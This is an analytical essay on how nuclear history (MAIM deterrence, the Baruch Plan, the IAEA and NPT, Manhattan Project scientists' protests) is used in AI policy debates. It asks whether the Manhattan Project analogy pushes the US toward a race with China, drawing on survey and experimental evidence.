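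MAIM depends on each side knowing roughly how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's progress. China might stockpile chips for a nationwide cloud service, and American officials might mistake this for a push to superintelligence and attack. Or American spies might count China's chips correctly but miss a new training method that made them far more productive, much as DeepSeek's progress surprised Washington in January 2025. Closer spying would help prevent these mistakes, but it would often also let spies steal the advances they observe.

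Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that the talks and inspections they propose would improve that information. This is fair, but a government that has already prepared its attacks can act on a mistake faster than one that hasn't.

It is also hard to say what should trigger an attack. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI takes over research gradually, so a country could approach full automation in steps too small to justify a strike. MIRI adds that a model built to write software will usually be better at AI research too, whatever its makers intended, and that developers keep finding ways to improve a model after training it. A government that waits for fully automated research may have very little time to respond.

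Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed exact lines. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and no one has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. But both sides would know about a national blackout the same day, whereas progress toward automated research is hard to see from outside. Coding agents already do important engineering work at AI companies, and an outsider can hardly tell whether a lab is a tenth of the way to automated research or nearly there.

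Sabotage may be too weak to deter anyone. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one after an attack. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it. If trying would leave a government about as badly off as not trying, it may as well try.

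An attacker could raise the penalty by threatening things other than AI, and MIRI thinks MAIM could drift toward ordinary war in this way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. Its rivals could then consider "sober next steps". Their argument gives good reason to expect delay, but not peace, because the next steps against a nuclear power that has ignored every warning would risk war.

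MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Doing so would also delay much useful AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it, and they expect better chips and algorithms to make any such standoff temporary. But they also think a race would raise the risk of escalation. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war as high under both mutual sabotage and an American national project. They rate loss of control and lasting tyranny as somewhat less likely under sabotage. These ratings are only judgments, but they seem about right. MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what a crash program would provoke than as a plan for keeping the peace.

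Some RAND analysts draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Each superpower eventually put enough missiles in submarines and hardened silos to survive a surprise attack, so neither had to fire early in a crisis. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to the weapons that a rival's AI might produce, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

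MAIM needs data centers to stay vulnerable to attack, while Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to be able to withstand it. Both positions have Cold War precedents. The superpowers protected their missiles, but in 1972 they agreed to leave most of their cities without missile defenses, so that neither could attack and expect to escape retaliation. Protecting data centers should calm a crisis if they mainly keep an economy and its defenses running, but it will look like preparation for conquest if one of them is about to produce a system that can disarm other countries.

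### The plans of 1946

The United States formally offered to give up the bomb while it was the only country that had it. The idea of international control went back to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, he had mainly come across as a possible security risk.

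In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, and Oppenheimer led its expert advisers. The advisers concluded that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to guess what each government intended to do with the output. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, finished in March, proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Any country that enriched uranium for itself would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave.

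The authority would do its own weapons research so it could recognize new dangers. It would spread its plants among several countries so no country would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages. The experts wrongly thought they could treat nuclear fuel to make it useless for weapons, and uranium turned out to be far more common than they believed.

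Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report, and the plan he took to the United Nations in June was tougher than the report. It promised swift punishment for violators and ended the Security Council veto on atomic matters. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until a later stage.

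Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their uranium and their secret research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to make a deal. Andrei Gromyko's counterproposal for the Soviet Union reversed the order. It required all bombs to be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect and left each country to punish its own violators. During the negotiations, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet support.

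*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article from Los Alamos, recounts that Oppenheimer called Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival. Many American officials also expected to keep their lead for years, so they saw little need to bargain it away. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet bomb, Groves was still writing that Soviet industry used axle grease where American industry used fine lubricating oils.

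Zaidi and Dafoe still find the episode useful for thinking about AI. A frightening technology and the shock of war made the extreme idea of international control respectable enough to become official policy within months. Some of its supporters were pragmatic, such as James Byrnes, who came to favor cooperation after the bomb failed to help him in his talks with Molotov. Scientists had real influence, but they spent much of 1946 fighting over domestic control of atomic energy, which left them less time for the international plan.

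The plan failed, but Zaidi and Dafoe argue that a single case can't show that such plans always fail, and that people can learn more from how officials made each decision than from the result. They also argue that AI would be harder to control in some ways, because its progress is harder to verify and its military value may keep growing, whereas extra warheads add little once a country can retaliate. On the other hand, today's great powers know more about one another than Truman and Stalin did.

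*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a LessWrong post that applies the plan's history to superintelligence, treats the Soviet test of 1949 as the end of any chance for a central authority. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, asks, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" If we are, Aschenbrenner's advice to offer China terms only once the United States is clearly going to win would repeat Baruch's mistake. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose 2025 report Hatz summarizes, conclude that a proposal locking in one country's lead will never look fair to its rival.

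### Agencies and treaties for AI

The agency that governments created was much weaker than the one Oppenheimer's group had wanted. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered nuclear know-how to countries that promised to use it peacefully, under the name Atoms for Peace. His offer led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but doesn't own the industry. Summerscales notes that India and Pakistan received help for peaceful nuclear work and later built bombs. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program while the agency was checking its declared sites.

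The IAEA remains the favorite model of AI executives. Horowitz and Kahn report that when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he recommended an international institution like the agency. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed one for superintelligence in May 2023. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes something closer to Eisenhower's bargain. Member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essentials to countries that stayed out.

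Countries left outside would see the scheme as a club of rich states protecting its lead, a complaint many have also made about the nuclear rules. O'Keefe's answer is to share the benefits, and the sharing would have to be generous, since AI is worth far more to most economies than nuclear power was. Another objection is Horowitz and Kahn's doubt that chip controls can last, but even temporary controls could slow the spread of dangerous systems while governments negotiate.

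Inspectors would also need something to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a device that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for what an AI model might do. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest starting with measures that help each side better understand the other's military AI.

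RAND's study finds a better precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In the early 1960s, US defense secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Australia and Japan. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, this prospect led the United States and the Soviet Union into a tacit partnership to stop the spread. Only four of the eight countries built the bomb, and one, South Africa, later gave it up. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could cooperate because each had become vulnerable to the other and neither wanted more nuclear states. They don't expect a similar treaty for AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

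In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution paper, Ferguson (2026) is less willing to wait. He compares the present to the years just before the Cuban missile crisis and wants Washington and Beijing to go straight to a détente like the one that followed in the 1970s. His immediate worry is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software. China had nothing like it, and he thinks Xi Jinping could reasonably fear an American cyberattack. Xi might respond by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, perhaps just by insisting on collecting customs duties there, which would give him power over the factories that make the most advanced chips.

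Ferguson proposes that the United States and China use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading. He also wants American companies to agree not to release ever stronger models to the public. He concedes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up in nuclear forces, but argues that China should want to talk now because it is behind and exposed. The Soviet Union was also behind and exposed in 1946, and Stalin chose to build a bomb. Ferguson's plan therefore depends on American restraint, which he says the country's leaders seldom show today.

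Another difficulty is that a ban on spreading the abilities of early 2026 might come too late. Ferguson cites Anthropic's own estimate that open-source and foreign models would match Mythos within six to 18 months. An agreement would therefore have to cover more powerful models that only a few companies have. Still, both governments have reason to keep such models from criminals and terrorists, whichever country is ahead.

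### Refusal and protest

The physicist Joseph Rotblat quit the Manhattan Project once he knew that Germany had given up on a bomb, and left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He disproved most of it, but had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. In a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled that many colleagues said they stayed to see whether the bomb would work, and some said they feared for their careers.

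In June 1945 seven of the scientists who protested at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, proposed showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island before using it on a city. The protesters did not ask for the project to stop. The seven warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder to achieve. They thought other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. A panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi answered that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

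In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project with Einstein's letter, got 69 colleagues to sign a petition with him. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities. Groves held on to the petition until the beginning of August, and Truman probably never saw it.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, applied this history to intelligent machines in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a *Wired* essay of April 2000. He was struck that the Manhattan Project had continued after Germany's defeat removed its original purpose, and he attributed this mostly to momentum. He wanted scientists to give up research on the most dangerous technologies, including robots that might replace people, and to take an oath like the one doctors take. In 2022 the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield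 used Szilard's story and the missile gap to urge people worried about AI to check whether they were really in a race before joining one.

In July 2023 Christopher Nolan, the director of *Oppenheimer*, said that leading AI researchers were calling the present their "Oppenheimer moment" and asking what responsibilities they had. Alex Karp used the same phrase that month to argue for building AI weapons.

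Refusal has rarely stopped anything. The first atomic test took place less than seven months after Rotblat left, and someone else can usually do the work of a person who resigns. Katja Grace found that even Szilard's earlier campaign to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Rotblat had more effect later, as a founder of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control in private. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

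Refusing may give AI researchers more power than it gave Rotblat. Ferguson puts the number of elite AI engineers and data scientists in the world in the hundreds and lists their scarcity among the few limits on the race. Researchers who refuse can also explain their reasons in public, which Rotblat could not do during the war. But a company can hire replacements or let a rival get ahead, and the researchers' power will shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

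Franck and Szilard protested only when the bomb was nearly ready. A protest that late in AI development might come too late to prevent a loss of control, because a system could become dangerous while its developers are still training and testing it. For people who fear this, Rotblat's decision to stop working on the bomb is the closer precedent.

The table sets out the main lessons that people have drawn from these episodes.

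| Episode | Lesson drawn | Policy for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War deterrence; sabotage of Iran's nuclear program | Rivals will not let one country finish a project that could dominate them (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Threats of sabotage, with agreed limits and later inspections |
| Steps that stabilized the Cold War rivalry | Avoiding disaster matters more than coming first (Frelinger and Mueller) | A resilient AI industry and defenses against AI-made weapons |
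| Acheson–Lilienthal Report and Baruch Plan, 1946 | Governments will consider radical plans after a shock, but may not trust one another enough to carry them out (Zaidi and Dafoe) | Serious work on international control, with modest expectations |
| Atoms for Peace and the IAEA, 1953–1957 | Countries may accept limits in return for benefits (O'Keefe) | Shared benefits, domestic safety rules and joint control of chips |
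| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Rivals cooperate once both are vulnerable (Boudreaux and colleagues) | A shared idea of a stable balance before a treaty |
| Cuban missile crisis and the détente of the 1970s | Rivals should agree on limits before a crisis forces them to (Ferguson) | A US–China agreement to stop the most powerful models from spreading |
| The bomb project's continuation after the German threat had gone | A project can outlive its purpose (Joy), and the race may not be real (Belfield) | Refusal to do the most dangerous research; evidence of a race before joining one |

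## Whether the nuclear comparison itself implies that the first mover wins

People who want states to deter one another, sign treaties or refuse dangerous work use the same history as Karp and Aschenbrenner, and many of them are at least as worried about AI, but they don't conclude that the United States should race. This counts against the common complaint that anyone who uses the nuclear comparison is in effect telling governments to develop advanced AI before their rivals do.

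The complaint that the nuclear comparison implies the first mover wins could mean three things, and each would need different evidence. It could be a logical claim that anyone who accepts the comparison must also accept that the first mover wins. It could be a psychological claim that the comparison makes people think of a winner unless something else stops them. Or it could be a claim about particular audiences, who hear a call to race because they already believe they are in one.

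| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison entails that the first mover wins | An argument that gets from one to the other with no extra premises | One person who accepts the comparison and consistently rejects the conclusion |
| The comparison suggests it by default | People favor racing more after hearing the comparison than after an equally grave warning without it | No difference between the two groups |
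| Some audiences hear it because of what they already believe | The same words move people who fear China more than others, or belief in a race came before the comparison | All audiences respond alike |

The default effect and the audience effect could both be real, because a comparison might have a small influence on everyone and a large one on people who fear China.

### Accepting the comparison and rejecting the race

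The nuclear comparison does not logically imply that the first mover wins. People can draw other conclusions from it without contradicting themselves, even if those conclusions turn out to be wrong. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare superintelligence to nuclear weapons and recommend deterrence. Oppenheimer's group, which knew more about the bomb than almost anyone, recommended in 1946 that a United Nations authority take control of the whole field. Most of the 43 works that Hatz reviewed draw lessons about control, stability or safety.

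An advocate of racing could rightly object that Hendrycks and his co-authors think the first mover would win, and doubt only that its rivals would let it finish. But their belief that the first mover would win doesn't come from nuclear history. The United States had the bomb alone for four years and did not dominate the Soviet Union. Someone who compared AI only with the bomb would expect a short monopoly, modest gains in negotiations, and then a rival with the same weapon. To illustrate overwhelming superiority, Aschenbrenner and Amodei both chose 1991, the year of the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, rather than 1945.

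The lesson also depends on when the account ends. The United States is the winner if it ends in August 1945, but if it continues to the Soviet test of 1949 or the Cuban crisis of 1962, both governments are frightened. Using the name "Manhattan Project" ends the account in 1945, at its most encouraging point.

A historical analogy cannot by itself imply that the first mover wins. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz 2024) adopts the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong's definition of an analogy as an inference that events alike in one respect "may" be alike in another. Anyone who uses the analogy still has to show that they are.

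### Changing the name in the commission's sentence

The commission asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Replacing "Manhattan Project" with another name is a simple way to see how much it adds to that sentence.

The sentence still works with Apollo in place of the Manhattan Project. Apollo was also a state-directed race against a communist rival, and Kuiken named the two together when he explained to Axios how the government could use contracts. The main difference is that the Soviet Union was no less safe after losing the race to the Moon. In September 1963 President Kennedy, who had started the American effort, even proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go together. Hatz cites a study by Joslyn Barnhart that stresses how much prestige drove the space race and suggests that it may drive the AI rivalry too. So a country can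 race hard even when winning would not disarm its rival. But an Apollo for AGI would need some other justification for risking a loss of control, since few people would accept that risk to avoid embarrassment.

Comparing AI to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, nearly contradicts the claim that the first mover wins. European states set up CERN together, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. Yet this is also a nuclear comparison. The N in CERN stands for "nucléaire", and Hatz used "CERN" as a search term to find works that draw on the nuclear domain.

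A "pandemic preparedness-like program" dedicated to racing to and acquiring something makes sense only if that thing is a vaccine or a test, as in Operation Warp Speed, rather than the danger itself. This is some evidence that the choice of comparison matters, but it doesn't prove that the language of disease keeps governments from racing. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

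Without the name "Manhattan Project", the commission's sentence still asks for a program dedicated to racing to and acquiring AGI. If the name stays but the rival is removed, most of the urgency about being first disappears. Americans have called for Manhattan Projects for clean energy and for cancer, and they meant little more than a large effort in a hurry. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, emphasized the rival in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

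The name "Manhattan Project" still suggests a happy ending. The Asia Research Institute's *Beware of Munich*, an essay about the analogies Americans might use in a crisis over Taiwan, warns that an analogy lets a policymaker "insert his predicted outcome into the narrative". In the popular story of the Manhattan Project, the effort succeeds and the war ends. An audience with this story in mind may not notice that Kuiken never explained what the first mover would gain.

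Only the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which succeeded, implies a winner. Nuclear war is a disaster that nobody wins, and replacing "nuclear war" with "asteroid impact" in the 2023 statement would not change its meaning much. Critics of "the nuclear comparison" often don't distinguish between the two comparisons.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has called for an Apollo-style effort on AI, but he opposes a race to build AGI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he asks governments to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and to develop "Tool AI" that people can control. He cites nuclear technology as a precedent for stopping the race, because people set limits on it and decided that there were things they would not do. But he also thinks the nuclear comparison is partly driving the race, because countries privately expect AGI to change warfare as much as nuclear weapons did.

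The substitutions support a modest version of the claim about psychology. "Manhattan Project" does suggest that the first mover wins, though "racing" and "China" suggest this more strongly. But this tests what words mean to someone reading slowly, which officials rarely have time to do.

### Whether officials think with analogies

In *Analogies at War* (1992), Khong studied how Lyndon Johnson's government decided in 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Using declassified documents and interviews with senior officials, he argues that officials used analogies to work out what to do, as well as to defend it afterwards. The three that mattered most were the Korean War, the appeasement of Hitler at Munich in 1938, and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954.

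In Khong's account, the Korean War explains more than any other analogy. It gave officials reason to think that American troops could save the southern half of a divided country. Officials also remembered that China had entered that war when American troops came too close to its border, which helps explain why Johnson escalated step by step and held back from the heaviest attacks on North Vietnam. Hostility to communism could account for the decision to fight, but not so easily for that restraint. The strength of Khong's method is that it checks an analogy against the details of a decision, which the analogy should have shaped if it really guided the decision.

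Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, reached the opposite conclusion about Congress. They studied how members used the Munich and Vietnam analogies in the 1991 debate over war with Iraq, and found that ideology and party determined members' choices. Members mostly added the analogies afterwards as justification.

Both findings can be right, since Khong studied advisers arguing in private and Taylor and Rourke studied politicians in Congress, who have voters to satisfy. The US–China commission falls somewhere between the two, because its members talk among themselves and then write for Congress.

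One way to apply Khong's approach is to look at what each advocate borrowed from the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner borrowed a great deal, including Szilard's secrecy, the guarded site and the wartime pact with Britain, so he seems to have reasoned with the analogy. The commission borrowed a priority rating and a reliance on contractors, but it left out the secrecy, the parallel methods and the military command, and set no deadline. Kuiken's main argument, that China might surprise everyone, doesn't depend on the Manhattan Project. The commission probably used the name mostly as a label for something big and urgent, although records of its private discussions could show otherwise.

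According to Transformer, China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and Chinese policy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Here too, the comparison may have shaped the policy, or officials who wanted the policy may have picked a comparison to suit it.

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law, collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* and noted what each emphasizes to policymakers. He lists nuclear weapons as the example of AI as a "critical strategic asset", which draws attention to geopolitics, races between states and proliferation. He lists AI as a driver of catastrophic risk separately, with an emphasis on aligning AI with human values and on whether to pause. People who call AI "like nuclear weapons" may have either in mind. The emphases are Maas's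 own judgment, and his list doesn't measure how the analogies affect people who hear them.

He also describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read that crime was a "beast" preferred tougher policing, while people who read that it was a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health. Most of the virus group still chose policing, though by a smaller majority. If the nuclear comparison works the same way, it would change some opinions but leave most as they were. It may not do even that, because a later team led by Gerard Steen found no such effect in similar experiments.

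### What the experiments measured

Blair, Lendway and Schwartz ran the largest test of historical analogies in foreign policy, three experiments with a total of 4,444 American adults in 2023 and 2024. Participants read about a crisis in 2030 and how the president planned to respond. In one story, China invaded Taiwan and the president proposed a strong military response. Some participants also read that the president had compared the situation to Munich, while others read no justification. Other stories used analogies to the Cuban missile crisis, the Bosnian War, Vietnam and the American war in the Philippines.

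On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It also raised the share who expected the policy to succeed by 7.8 points and improved opinions of the president's qualities by 14.2. In the last experiment, analogies did better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling but no better than the advice of government experts. The version published in 2026, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*, adds that the other justifications work in similar ways.

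The analogies' effects were much the same for Democrats and Republicans and for hawks and doves, which is evidence against the idea that analogies work only on people who already agree. The Vietnam and Philippine analogies had no clear effect. The president used them to argue against overthrowing Iran's government, but the policy he needed to defend was a limited strike on its nuclear sites. Blair and colleagues suspect that an analogy persuades best when it directly supports the chosen policy. If they are right, the Manhattan Project analogy should help someone arguing for a crash program but do little for someone warning about extinction.

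But the president in these stories always explained what lesson to draw. The experiments show that an analogy can persuade people when its lesson is stated, but they did not test which lesson people would draw from the analogy alone. None of the experiments concerned AI.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* offers a closer test, part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. All respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article, chosen at random from three. One quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

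Only the article with Musk's warning made a clear difference, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China changed little. This suggests that a warning of catastrophe can make people less keen to race, which is the opposite of what critics of the nuclear comparison fear. This is weak evidence, though, because the Hawking article also warned of catastrophic war and had no such effect, so the result might be due to Musk or to chance. And because everyone had read about an arms race first, GovAI could not measure the effect of that phrase alone.

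*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes a large experiment in late 2021 that sent emails about AI policy to more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and some only described the think tank sending them. Compared with the plain description, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. A later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), says that one story was about growing competition with China and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators responded equally to both subjects, so they didn't seem especially eager for a race with China. But state legislators don't run foreign policy, and the experiment measured whether they opened a link or signed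 up for a webinar, not what policies they chose.

No experiment in this report tests how officials or anyone else respond to the nuclear comparison for AI. A good experiment would give each participating national-security staff member one of several versions of the same warning. One version would say only that AI could kill everyone, another would add a comparison to nuclear war, and another would propose a Manhattan Project. Half of each group would also read about China as a rival. The researchers could see which wording raises support for a crash program, and whether it does so when China isn't mentioned.

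### Who hears a call to race

Americans have heard a great deal about AI and nuclear weapons since 2023, but surveys don't show most of them concluding that the country must build superintelligence first. In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for caution, but Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* also found a majority for stricter rules in April 2026, even when the question said that China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, saw a gap between people in power and voters, although the poll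 Jones reported on came from a campaign by artists who have their own dispute with AI companies.

Most Americans consider it important for their country to lead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people rated American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten for importance. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 22% of Americans considered it not too important, or not at all important, for their country to be the world's leader in developing AI. People can want their country to lead in AI and still want strict rules for it. Change Research found Republican voters more opposed to regulating AI than Democrats or independents, although more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

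RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that this worry reflects people's general view of China and has little to do with AI in particular. That view had hardened before the warnings of 2023. Smeltz and Kafura reported in *Do Republicans and Democrats Want a Cold War with China?* that in 2020 a majority of Americans called China's rise a critical threat, for the first time in nearly two decades. An experiment in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?* found that reminders of the Chinese threat, without any mention of the bomb, made both Democrats and Republicans more assertive on foreign policy.

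Several officials in the second Trump administration doubt that AGI is close, according to Transformer, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Yet they still talk about winning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and the energy secretary spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". If the belief in a race came from thinking of AGI as a nuclear weapon, it ought to weaken in people who don't expect AGI soon. Instead, these officials seem to believe in a race with a different goal.

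So people often believe in a race without the comparison, and many who hear it don't want one. Both facts fit the claim about audiences better than the claim about a default, at least for the public. They are weaker evidence about national-security officials, whom pollsters rarely question and whose job is to imagine what rivals might do with a weapon.

### Whether the warnings led to the recommendation

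When the commission published its report in November 2024, some people who had spent years warning about AI blamed their own movement. The order of events makes this look plausible, since the extinction statement came out in May 2023, Karp's essay that July, and Aschenbrenner's in June 2024.

American warnings about Chinese competition in AI, and measures to counter it, began before the extinction statement. Transformer, citing a report in *The New Yorker*, says that in 2017, the year of China's national AI plan, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. It adds that one official later decided the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competition. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt asked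 for much more military spending on AI, and in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

The commission's record supports the rivalry explanation. Congress created it to watch China, and its members called for a race in quantum computing a year after they proposed the AGI program, although no group of leading scientists had warned that quantum computers might kill everyone. Kuiken also based the case for the AGI program on rivalry, not on the danger of AGI.

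Rivalry with China explains why the commission wanted to win a race, but it explains less well why the commission chose AGI as the goal. A commission worried only about trade and weapons could have asked for better chips, more drones or faster adoption of AI in factories. AI companies and people who study catastrophic risk had spent years developing the idea that AGI is a single finishing line and that whoever crosses it first gains permanent power. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" before policymakers in Washington did.

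Transformer describes how such ideas reached the government. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, was among the officials behind the chip controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded research centers that advised the administration and a program that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. After ChatGPT appeared, officials increasingly believed that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance. Transformer's main funder is the same foundation under a new name, so the publication had little reason to exaggerate this influence.

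The most likely explanation therefore combines several causes. Even without the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, hostility to China would probably have produced a call for some kind of race in 2024. People who feared AI and companies that wanted to build it helped make AGI the goal. How much the statement added is unknown, though Kuiken, Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg, who worked on the proposal, could say what they had been reading. Helberg was advising Karp at the time, which is a more direct link to the recommendation than any through the Center for AI Safety.

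### What silence would have changed

Bostrom's attention hazard describes a listener who learns from a warning that something is powerful but ignores the danger. Kuiken's stated reasons seem to fit this description, since he treats AGI as a capability worth having and the possibility that nobody could control it as a risk along the way. His argument doesn't mention extinction, but that omission doesn't show whether the warnings influenced him. He could have ignored that part of them or never read them.

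The hazard is greatest when the listener knows little and trusts the speaker. By May 2023, the US and Chinese governments already knew more than a little about AI. OpenAI and DeepMind had said for years that they were trying to build AGI, and ChatGPT was publicly available, so the two governments could hardly have learned from a few hundred signatures that AI was important.

But they may have made the claim more believable. An official can easily discount a company that boasts about its product, but not Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. Experts with nothing to sell are more effective at alerting the public, and also defense ministries, for the same reason.

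Silence would also have had drawbacks. Altman, Karp and the contractors would have kept talking about China, while officials would have heard less from people who thought that winning might be fatal. Voters who prefer caution would have had fewer experts on their side. Silence can also give a secret away, as when Flyorov guessed that the American bomb project existed because fission papers had stopped appearing. AI companies also had less to hide than Szilard did in 1940, since they were selling their technology by subscription.

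People who warn about AI can still choose their comparisons, even if silence was never a real option. The weak evidence available suggests that describing a race as dangerous does no harm and may reduce support for it. Comparing AI to nuclear war presents the race as dangerous. "Manhattan Project" is poorly suited to this, even in the title of a proposal for safety research such as the Foundation for American Innovation's, because someone who reads just the title learns only that somebody wants another Manhattan Project. A writer who needs an example of a government moving quickly against a shared danger could use Operation Warp Speed.
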